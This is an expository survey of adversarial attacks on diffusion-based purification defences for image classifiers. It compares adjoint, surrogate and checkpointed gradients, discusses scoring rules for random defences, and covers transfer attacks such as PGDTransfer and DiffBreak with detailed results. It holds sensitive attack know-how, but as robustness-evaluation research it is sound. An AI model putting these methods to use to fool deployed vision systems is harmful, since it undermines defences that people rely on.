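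Each purification step adds fresh noise, so the attacker also needs expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several runs. Lee and Kim estimate that an attack with 200 steps of PGD, 20 runs per step and 30 network calls per run takes almost ten days on an Nvidia A100.

BPDA with the identity avoids the memory problem, so many developers treated it as the strongest practical attack. But the identity is a bad approximation of a diffusion purifier's Jacobian, because the purifier mixes pixels much more thoroughly than averaging two pixels does. Researchers have used three better approximations.

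**The adjoint method.** Nie and colleagues used this for DiffPure. It treats denoising as a continuous process. In the version without fresh noise, the image follows an equation dx/dt = v(x, t), and the gradient a of the loss with respect to the image follows

da/dt = −(∂v/∂x)ᵀ · a.

A numerical solver works back from the purified image to the input, reconstructing the intermediate images, so it stores almost nothing. An exact solver would give an exact gradient, but this one takes finite steps, so the images it reconstructs can drift from the ones the purifier produced.

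Lee and Kim compute the attack on a surrogate process, a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They use ordinary backpropagation through the surrogate and test the resulting examples on the full purifier. The gradient is exact for the surrogate but only approximates that of the full purifier.

**Checkpointing.** The attacker runs the full purifier but saves only the image and the random noise at each step. A 224 by 224 image takes about 0.6 megabytes, so 150 of them need only about 90. In the backward pass, the attacker takes the last step, recomputes its layers from the saved image and noise, backpropagates through them and discards them, and then moves on to the step before. In symbols,

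∂L/∂xₜ = (∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the image with t denoising steps still to go. The memory for the network's layers no longer depends on the number of steps, and the gradient is exact apart from rounding. The cost is time, because the computer carries out every denoising step twice.

### What Lee and Kim found

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT runs per step. They also tested a version of the purifier that denoises in only ten steps without adding fresh noise. Ten steps are few enough for ordinary backpropagation.

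| Purifier | Gradients | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.4% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate process | 20 | 46.8% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate process | 10 | 50.1% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate process | 4 | 62.9% |
| No fresh noise, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.5% |
| No fresh noise, 10 steps | Exact | 10 | 36.0% |
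| No fresh noise, 10 steps | Surrogate process | 4 | 36.4% |

The version without fresh noise gives the clearest evidence against the adjoint method, because both tests use the same purifier, number of steps and attack, and differ only in how the gradient is computed. Exact gradients lowered robust accuracy by 34.5 percentage points more than adjoint gradients did. The attack with adjoint gradients had missed about half of the vulnerable images. Gradients from a surrogate with only four steps worked almost as well as exact ones, so an exact gradient for a similar purifier can be far more useful than an inaccurate gradient for the purifier under attack.

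BPDA was even weaker, leaving DiffPure with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 46.8% under the surrogate process. GDMP, a purifier that runs a diffusion model four times in a row, had 75.6% accuracy under BPDA and 24.1% under the surrogate process.

GDMP also guides the image back towards the input during denoising to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without this guidance and with guidance based on two measures of similarity, the mean squared error and SSIM, which compares local structure.

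| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Surrogate process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

SSIM is by far the worst choice under the stronger attack. It pulls the image towards the input, which probably brings back some of the adversarial perturbation. But a developer who relied on BPDA would choose SSIM, because it raises clean accuracy by six points and seems to reduce robustness very little.

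The results depend on the choice of attack as well as the gradient. Against a version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, run with surrogate gradients, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy at 8/255, almost 17 points more than against PGD with EOT. Purification did not add to the robustness from adversarial training, although developers had hoped it would. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69.0% accuracy at 8/255 on its own, but only 58.2% with a diffusion purifier in front of it, and 53.0% when the purifier added more noise.

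### DiffAttack

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, were, by their own account, the first to use checkpointing against diffusion purifiers. They also added a second term to the loss, intended to deal with vanishing gradients:

L = L_class + λ · average over t of α(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ).

Here xₜ is the image at noise level t as noise is being added, x′ₜ is the image at the same level as noise is being removed, d is a distance, and α(t) and λ are weights. Raising the second term makes the purifier reconstruct the image badly. The attack applies this term at many noise levels, so some of its gradients pass through only a few steps.

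Kang and colleagues report that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 46.9%, from 70.6% under attacks that used the adjoint method. At 4/255 it fell less, from 82.8% to 71.9%. Attacks that only query the pipeline were weak at 8/255, where Square left accuracy at 82.8% and SPSA at 83.4%. This supports the earlier warning about gradient-free attacks on random defences, since either result alone would have made DiffPure look almost unaffected.

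The 46.9% is close to Lee and Kim's result, but the two teams may have counted successes differently. With a random purifier, the counting method can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Scoring a random defence

Suppose an attacker has computed one adversarial example for each of 100 images. After purification, the pipeline labels 40 of them correctly 95% of the time, 30 correctly 60% of the time and 30 correctly 10% of the time. The expected robust accuracy depends on the scoring rule.

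| Counts as robust if the pipeline is right | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one run | 59% |
| In a majority vote over 51 runs | 68% |
| In all of ten runs | 24% |
| In at least one of ten runs | 90% |

All four numbers describe the same adversarial examples and the same purifier. A majority vote turns a 60% chance of the right answer into near certainty and a 10% chance into almost none. Voting raises robust accuracy here because most of the uncertain images are classified correctly more often than not, and it would lower accuracy if most were usually misclassified. Requiring ten correct answers out of ten suits a service where the attacker can resubmit an image until it is misclassified. The last rule is the strictest for the attacker, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against random resizing, so their 0% can't be due to luck.

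A defender can also vote or average over many purification runs, which creates a different pipeline that needs its own attack. Lee and Kim found that combining up to 40 runs raised clean accuracy by as much as eight percentage points but left robust accuracy about the same.

If a researcher checks the label after every step of a 100-step attack and records a success at the first wrong answer, the attacker also gets 100 attempts, which can go unnoticed. A pipeline that classifies an image correctly 95% of the time would almost certainly get it wrong at least once in 100 runs, even if nobody had altered the image.

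### MEFA

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried to fix both the gradients and the scoring. They used checkpointing to compute gradients of the ordinary cross-entropy loss through the whole purifier. They then saved the finished adversarial examples and scored them separately, with new random noise. Their main score averages the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each image.

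Averaging over 50 purifications per image made the results much more stable. In three attacks on the same 60 images at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50.

Rescoring DiffAttack's examples in this way on 510 CIFAR-10 images raised DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 from the published 46.9% to 61.6%. Even with one purification per image, it was 55.5%. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to counting an attack as successful at the first wrong answer. Small samples may also have contributed, since many of DiffAttack's published accuracies are multiples of 1/64. The 46.9% figure is still relevant to an attacker who can resubmit images, but it doesn't measure accuracy against a single attempt.

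The table gives results for three purifiers under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, with 20 runs per step and 50 for scoring. The second purifier uses an older, discrete type of diffusion model. The third is energy-based, with 1,500 steps, and is modelled on the one in *Stochastic Security*.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
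| Energy-based, smooth | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

For DiffPure, this is about five points below Lee and Kim's result. Du and colleagues also ran the surrogate process on their own images and measured 50.6%, but clean accuracy in that test was only 87.1%, apparently because they used fewer denoising steps in the defence as well as the attack. The surrogate therefore already exposed most of the vulnerability that the adjoint method missed. It also takes about four minutes per image, compared with 18 for exact gradients and 23 for the adjoint method.

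Du and colleagues compared DiffAttack's code with their own and concluded that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method for DiffPure. If so, inaccurate gradients explain much of DiffAttack's weakness, and vanishing gradients may never have been the main obstacle, since exact gradients of the ordinary loss worked well. Running DiffAttack's extra loss with exact gradients would show whether that loss makes the attack stronger.

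The energy-based result needs a qualification. Each step of that purifier moves the image down the gradient of its energy U and adds noise n:

x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · n.

The Jacobian of one purification step is the identity minus (η²/2) times the matrix of second derivatives of U. The original energy network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the exact Jacobian is the identity. An attack using exact gradients is therefore the same as BPDA, and just as weak. For this reason, Du and colleagues trained a similar but smooth network and attacked that.

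The 6.1% figure is for this smooth version. The original purifier still scored 53.5% in their tests, close to the 54.9% its developers had reported. Its robustness is still doubtful, because a small change to the network's shape that barely affects BPDA lets PGD succeed on nearly every image. Hill co-wrote both the paper that introduced the purifier and the one that broke its smooth version.

### ImageNet at 4/255

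Four groups have attacked DiffPure in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 at the usual ImageNet budget.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | 67.8% | 28.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 77.0% | 22.0% |

The same kind of pipeline kept 63.2% accuracy in the non-adaptive test by Zhao, Zhai and colleagues. An attack that takes the purifier into account therefore lowers its accuracy by at least 22 percentage points, and by about 41 with exact gradients.

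The last row comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about four points. The sample was easier than usual, since the undefended classifiers got 90% of those images right. Harder images would probably have lowered the result further, which makes the low result more convincing. Lee and Kim's attack used only 20 PGD steps and a short surrogate, which may explain why it improved so little on the adjoint method here after doing so well on CIFAR-10.

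These results put DiffPure clearly behind adversarial training on a ResNet-50. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9% for DiffPure, slightly higher than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. Lee and Kim measured 39.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, which is close to 40.9% but well above DiffPure's 22%. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, a WideResNet-50-2, Du and colleagues measured 34%, compared with the 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

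### Attacks under a perceptual limit

The attacks described so far keep within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, instead limits the change with LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by their features inside a neural network. The attack makes low-frequency changes, such as gradual shifts in brightness or colour across a large area. A person may hardly notice these even if many colour values change by more than 8/255.

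Wesego and Rooshenas used DiffBreak to attack a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. One likely reason is that a diffusion purifier's noise hides fine detail much more than broad patterns, so the purifier keeps broad patterns as part of the picture.

This 0% can't be compared with the 41.8% for DiffPure at 8/255, because the two attacks choose from different sets of images. DiffPure can still have some robustness within the ℓ∞ budget, but the 0% means that this robustness may be of little use against an attacker who only needs the image to look right.

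### The defenders' replies

Some developers have responded with better purifiers, including Lee and Kim, whose method purifies the image eight times, with little noise at first and more later. Under attack, it kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine points more than DiffPure, and 42.2% on ImageNet at 4/255. They could attack it only through surrogates, and CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 62.7% depending on the surrogate. An attack with exact gradients might lower accuracy further.

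ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) is a more recent purifier. In a comparison by Wesego and Rooshenas, it kept 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT at 8/255, while DiffPure kept 81.4%. This is weak evidence that DiffPure is more robust, because BPDA misses most of the images on which DiffPure can be fooled.

Other purifiers optimise each image as it arrives. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that these are especially easy to test badly. Such a purifier repeats the step

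z ← z − η · ∇G(z),

where G is the quantity it tries to lower. The correct Jacobian of a step is the identity minus η times the second derivatives of G. By default, the PyTorch software treats ∇G(z) as a constant when it computes a gradient inside the loop. The second derivatives disappear, and the Jacobian becomes the identity. The researcher then believes that the attack runs through the whole purifier, when it is really BPDA with the identity. More EOT runs don't help, because the missing term is missing from every run.

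Leaving gradients out of an attack can greatly inflate a purifier's measured robustness. CLIPure optimises the image using CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. Its developers reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions on CIFAR-10. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing gradients and ran AutoAttack at 8/255, both accuracies fell to 0%.

Their own purifier, TARO, also loses accuracy under a more complete attack. In the main tests, they used 20 steps of PGD with EOT at 8/255 and approximated the gradient with a single step of the purifier. The basic version of TARO kept 88.3% accuracy. When they ran AutoAttack through every step of the purifier on 128 images, it kept 71.1%. A version that adds a model of adversarial perturbations, trained on examples of them, kept 87.5% in the same test.

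All three numbers are higher than the 66.0% they list for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture, but there are reasons to doubt them. The complete test used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found much weaker than PGD against random purifiers, and nobody has reported a long PGD attack on TARO with exact gradients and EOT. The stronger version also loses only 3.5 points from its clean accuracy of 91.0%, although the classifier behind it has no robustness of its own. A loss that small could mean that the purifier is very good or that the attack is failing. A simple check would be to raise the attack budget and see whether accuracy falls to zero.

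In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues found that realistic compression networks also resisted adaptive attacks better than less realistic ones. These networks are easier to test than diffusion purifiers because an attacker doesn't need EOT or checkpointing and can spend the computation on a longer search. But compression involves rounding, so the attack's success still depends on how well it approximates that step.

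## Examples computed through one purifier and tried on another

An attacker who does not have the target's purifier can still account for purification by putting a different one, the surrogate purifier, in front of a classifier and running PGD through both. The attacker then tries the finished examples on the target pipeline, which they have never queried. This is a transfer attack because the attacker uses no information from the target, and it is also adaptive because the search accounts for purification.

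If g_s is the surrogate purifier and g_t the target's, the attacker looks for

δ* = argmax L(f(g_s(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

and the tester checks whether

f(g_t(x + δ*)) = y.

The two-pixel example shows why an inexact surrogate can be enough. The classifier's score is 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.98, and the image (0.5, 0.5) is a cat. Suppose the target purifier replaces both pixels with the weighted mean 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, and the attacker's surrogate uses the plain mean. The target pipeline's score is

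2(0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂) − 0.98 = 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.98.

An attack through the plain mean lowers both pixels by 4/255. Both of the target's weights are positive, so this is also the best attack on the target, and the score falls from 0.020 to −0.011. An attack on the bare classifier lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which only reduces the target's score to 0.014, so the target still classifies the image as a cat. An attack computed on a surrogate with the wrong weights can therefore work just as well on the target, as long as the weights have the right signs.

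### Surrogates close to the target

Some attacks described as white-box already work this way. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with examples they computed through a shortened purifier and tested on the full one. They also tried changing the sampler, the rule for removing noise with the diffusion network. The DDPM sampler, unlike DDIM, adds fresh noise at every step. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for two amounts of added noise on a scale of 1,000 levels.

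| Noise level | Target's sampler | Attack through the same sampler | Attack through the other sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | DDPM | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| 100 | DDIM | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| 200 | DDPM | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| 200 | DDIM | 51.3% | 53.6% |

The attack's success rate drops by between 1.7 and 3.4 percentage points when the attacker uses a different sampler from the defence's. This is a mild test, since both pipelines use the same diffusion network and the same classifier.

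The best surrogate sometimes has fewer rounds of adding and removing noise than the target purifier. Lee and Kim's attack worked best against a three-round purifier when it was computed through a two-round surrogate, and against a five-round purifier when it was computed through a three-round surrogate. A shorter surrogate probably gives less noisy gradients, which can make up for the mismatch.

A bad surrogate can make the attack useless. Räber and colleagues attacked Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier on 100 images, using a U-net's gradient in place of the purifier's own. Accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim's surrogate process had reduced the same purifier's accuracy to 42.2% with half that budget.

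### PGDTransfer

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on purifiers that differ much more. Their attack, PGDTransfer, is ordinary PGD through a surrogate purifier. The surrogate adds as much noise as DiffPure uses on ImageNet and removes it with DDIM in three steps. Three steps fit in memory, so ordinary backpropagation gives the surrogate's exact gradients.

The attacker takes 40 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255. At each step, the attacker purifies the current image five times with fresh noise, classifies the results with an undefended ResNet-50 and averages the losses. The image with the highest average loss then goes through each target purifier and the same ResNet-50.

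The targets are the eight purifiers that Wang, Zheng and colleagues had tested with plain PGD, which succeeded on 16.5% of images on average. They also ran five existing attacks through the DDIM surrogate: BPDA with EOT, DiffAttack, DiffBreak, DiffPGD and DiffHammer. DiffPGD is PGD with a single purification per step, and DiffHammer combines five purifications in a different loss. The table gives success rates on 500 images, with a limit of 4/255 for every attack except DiffBreak, which has a perceptual limit. The last row is a recalculated average that excludes the undefended classifier.

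| Target | BPDA + EOT | DiffPGD | DiffHammer | DiffBreak | DiffAttack | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 88.8% | 69.0% | 66.4% | 49.6% | 81.6% | 87.6% |
| Gaussian | 81.8% | 88.0% | 87.4% | 69.4% | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 68.8% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| SSNI | 64.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% | 63.4% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| JPEG | 54.2% | 67.4% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
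| MimicDiffusion | 48.6% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| DCDefense | 22.6% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 56.4% | 65.6% | 69.6% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 15.8% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 47.6% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Average of the eight | 47.6% | 65.6% | 64.3% | 59.1% | 76.2% | 79.5% |

PGDTransfer's published average of 80.4% includes the undefended classifier. Without it, the average is 79.5%. The purifiers' errors on clean images account for about 7 of those 79.5 points, so the attack adds about 72.

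The result for DiffPure is close to what attackers have achieved with full access. PGDTransfer cut its accuracy from 95.2% to 36.4%, a relative drop of 62%. Du and colleagues, using exact gradients, cut it from 77% to 22%, a relative drop of 71%. The comparison is rough because they used different images and a longer attack, but it suggests that keeping the exact purifier secret protects DiffPure very little if the attacker has its classifier.

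The non-adaptive test can greatly overstate robustness, as it did for SSNI. Under plain PGD, SSNI looked as robust as DiffPure, but PGDTransfer fooled it on 91.2% of images at the same budget, almost 28 points more than for DiffPure.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn operators who switch between defences at random. If an operator picked one of these eight purifiers at random for each image, an attacker using PGDTransfer would not know which one was in use but would still succeed 79.5% of the time on average.

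The attack's success depends most on averaging over several purifications. With one purification per step, PGDTransfer is the same as DiffPGD and fools DiffPure on 49.0% of images at 4/255. Five purifications raise this to 63.6% and ten to 67.4%, but ten no longer fit in memory together, and the time per image rises from 2.3 minutes to 21.4. The number of denoising steps in the surrogate matters less. Success against DiffPure is 57.6% with one step, 63.6% with three and 64.0% with five.

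DiffAttack did slightly worse than PGDTransfer on all eight purifiers. Its extra loss did not help here, perhaps because gradients hardly vanish over three steps, but DiffAttack also modifies the surrogate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude from the table that a weakness shared by the purifiers, rather than clever attack design, explains the transfer. The table supports the narrower claim that a simple attack is enough. It is less reliable for ranking the attacks, because they adapted the rival attacks to their own protocol, giving each the same surrogate and 40 steps. This probably hurt DiffBreak the most, because they set its LPIPS limit at 0.0258 to match the perceptual distance of PGDTransfer's examples.

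At the larger budget of 8/255, PGDTransfer fooled DiffPure on 97.8% of images, and at 16/255 it fooled every pipeline on every image. The targeted results at 16/255 are harder to attribute to general image damage. PGDTransfer produced the chosen class on 66.0% of images with DiffPure and on 80.9% on average over the eight purifiers, while plain PGD never produced it with DiffPure. The examples therefore contain a specific pattern that survives purifiers the attacker did not use.

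### Which purifier makes a good surrogate

The choice of surrogate purifier can decide whether the attack works. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues repeated PGDTransfer at 4/255 with the mean filter as the surrogate, the examples fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. DiffPure misclassifies 4.8% of the same images without an attack, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect. The result was similar with the Gaussian purifier as the surrogate, at 7.8%.

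Examples computed through each of the two filters succeeded against the other 99.8% and 100% of the time. They succeeded less often against JPEG (35.8% and 39.4%) and MimicDiffusion (44.4% and 54.8%), and no more than 17% of the time against any of the other four diffusion purifiers.

Examples made through the DDIM surrogate fool the mean filter's pipeline on 94.2% of images, but examples made through the mean filter hardly ever fool DiffPure. One plausible reason is that the filter removes only fine detail, so an attack through it can use any smooth pattern. A diffusion purifier also removes many smooth patterns that don't look like part of a photograph, so a perturbation that survives it will usually survive the filter too.

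An attacker who doesn't know the target should therefore choose a strong surrogate. But four of the five diffusion targets add noise up to the same level as the surrogate, and purifiers for ImageNet often use the same public diffusion network. If the ones tested here do, the surrogate is little more than a shortened DiffPure, and success against such similar purifiers is weaker evidence of transfer to unrelated designs. The results for JPEG and the two filters are better evidence of transfer between different kinds of purifier.

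### Sensitivity maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' own explanation is that different purifiers leave the same regions of an image sensitive to attack. Some of the purifiers have no usable gradients to compare, so the researchers instead measured how each purifier's output responds to random changes and recorded the result in an "adversarial sensitivity map".

1. Purify the image ten times and average the outputs.
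2. Raise or lower every colour value by 16/255 at random, purify the result ten times, and average again. Repeat this with five random patterns.
3. For each colour value of the output, compare the five new averages with the first one.
4. Label the value 0 if it never moved by more than 2/255. Label it −1 if it moved further than that every time and always in the same direction, although the input value went both up and down. Label it +1, meaning sensitive, in all other cases.

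They compared two maps A and B by their cosine similarity,

A · B / (‖A‖₂ ‖B‖₂),

which is 1 for identical maps, and averaged it over 100 images. Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity, and many pairs had a high one.

A positive similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two purifiers each label 80% of the values +1 and the rest 0, at random and independently of each other. They share no regions except by chance, yet their expected similarity is

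0.8² / 0.8 = 0.8.

The mean filter averages 25 values. At about 94% of positions, random changes of 16 levels move that average by more than two levels in at least one of five trials. The filter's map is therefore almost entirely +1 and will resemble any map with many more +1s than −1s. Comparing maps from different photographs would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

The similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer much better in one direction than the other between diffusion purifiers and filters. To explain this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues add that a good surrogate has few sensitive values, which forces the attack to use regions that other purifiers also leave sensitive. That fits their results, but they compared only three surrogates, and the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that a stronger purifier leaves fewer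 patterns for an attack to use.

Even a strong correlation between map similarity and transfer would not show that one causes the other. Edges and textures in the photograph may shape every purifier's map, and the shared classifier may account for the transfer. The maps also exclude the classifier, so a value can count as sensitive without affecting the predicted class. A more direct test would be to build purifiers with different maps and see whether attacks transfer less between them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest such purifiers as a future defence.

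### Changing the classifier as well

The main limit of the PGDTransfer results is that the surrogate and target pipelines end in the same ResNet-50 classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues fixed the classifier to isolate the effect of the purifier. As they argue, a shared classifier is not enough to guarantee transfer, since examples made through the mean filter still fail against DiffPure. However, the attack may still depend on the classifier being shared.

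Two results suggest that it does. PGDTransfer's examples fool the ResNet-50 on 87.6% of images with no purifier, so they exploit weaknesses of that particular network. Plain PGD at 4/255 transferred between undefended classifiers of different designs on only 2.8% of images.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiment with four adversarially trained classifiers points to the same conclusion. Those classifiers also had similar gradient-based sensitivity maps, and the team again attributes transfer between them to shared sensitivity. But PGD examples at 4/255 transferred from one classifier to another on only 5.8% of images on average. The low rate is partly expected, because robust classifiers are hard to fool even with full access, but it is still only about 18% of the rate PGD achieved with full access to the same targets.

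Optimising through a purifier may make examples transfer better between classifiers too, as random transformations do. A researcher could easily check this by saving the PGDTransfer examples and running them through DiffPure followed by a ConvNeXt or a vision transformer. The study is a preprint from July 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat it.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, come closer to changing both parts. Their attack uses no purifier. It encodes the image with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and adjusts the compressed code so that the decoded image raises a surrogate classifier's loss, averaged over random resizing and cropping. The decoder tends to produce broad, smooth changes, which may be hard for a purifier to separate from the picture itself.

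| Surrogate classifier | Success against DiffPure | Best of seven other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.1% | 44.8% |
| VGG-16 | 88.1% | 41.4% |

If the classifier behind DiffPure stayed the same when the surrogate changed, at least two of these rows involve a classifier that the attacker did not use. High success in all three rows would then mean that examples can transfer to a different purifier and a different classifier at the same time.

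The perturbations are much larger than 4/255, however. The stated budget is 16/255, and the attack penalises larger changes but does not forbid them. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 22.3 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per colour value. An image that stays within 16/255 cannot have a ratio below 24.0 dB, so at least some of the examples exceeded the limit. People also noticed the changes in a test, where eight participants judged 19.0% of the altered images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones.

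These results suggest that keeping both the purifier and the classifier secret may not protect a pipeline against large, smooth changes. They don't settle what happens at 4/255, where an attacker has far less room to compensate for using the wrong classifier.

### A transfer that failed

Wesego and Rooshenas ran a transfer test in which the purifiers resisted the attack. They made adversarial examples with DiffBreak against a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and tried them on two purifiers that optimise each image. One was the version of TARO that includes a model of adversarial perturbations. The other was AAOpt, their earlier purifier, which uses a similar model but only one noise level at a time. They used 64 images in each of three trials.

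| Purifier | Accuracy on examples made against DiffPure | Accuracy when DiffBreak attacks it directly |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 93.2% | 85.4% |
| TARO | 94.7% | 90.1% |

In Wesego and Rooshenas's main tests, this version of TARO classified 92.6% of clean images correctly, so there is no sign that the transferred examples affected it. The surrogate and the targets used the same type of classifier and the same diffusion model, but this was evidently not enough for the attack to transfer. The result counts against the claim that breaking one purifier exposes all the others.

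This result does not contradict the PGDTransfer experiment, which used different purifiers and a different attack. The eight targets in that experiment did not include TARO or AAOpt, which both rely on a model trained on examples of adversarial perturbations. None of Wang, Zheng and colleagues' simple filters has such a model. DiffBreak also transferred less well than PGDTransfer in the larger study, although it still fooled every pipeline on at least 47% of images.

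The direct attack on TARO also barely worked, which limits what the transfer test can show. TARO may have few adversarial examples of this kind, so an attacker would have almost nothing to transfer to it. Or the direct attack could be missing them, as may happen with a purifier that optimises each image. In that case, the transfer could have failed because DiffPure was the wrong surrogate for TARO, as the mean filter was for DiffPure. Examples computed through AAOpt would test TARO better, because the two purifiers work in much the same way.
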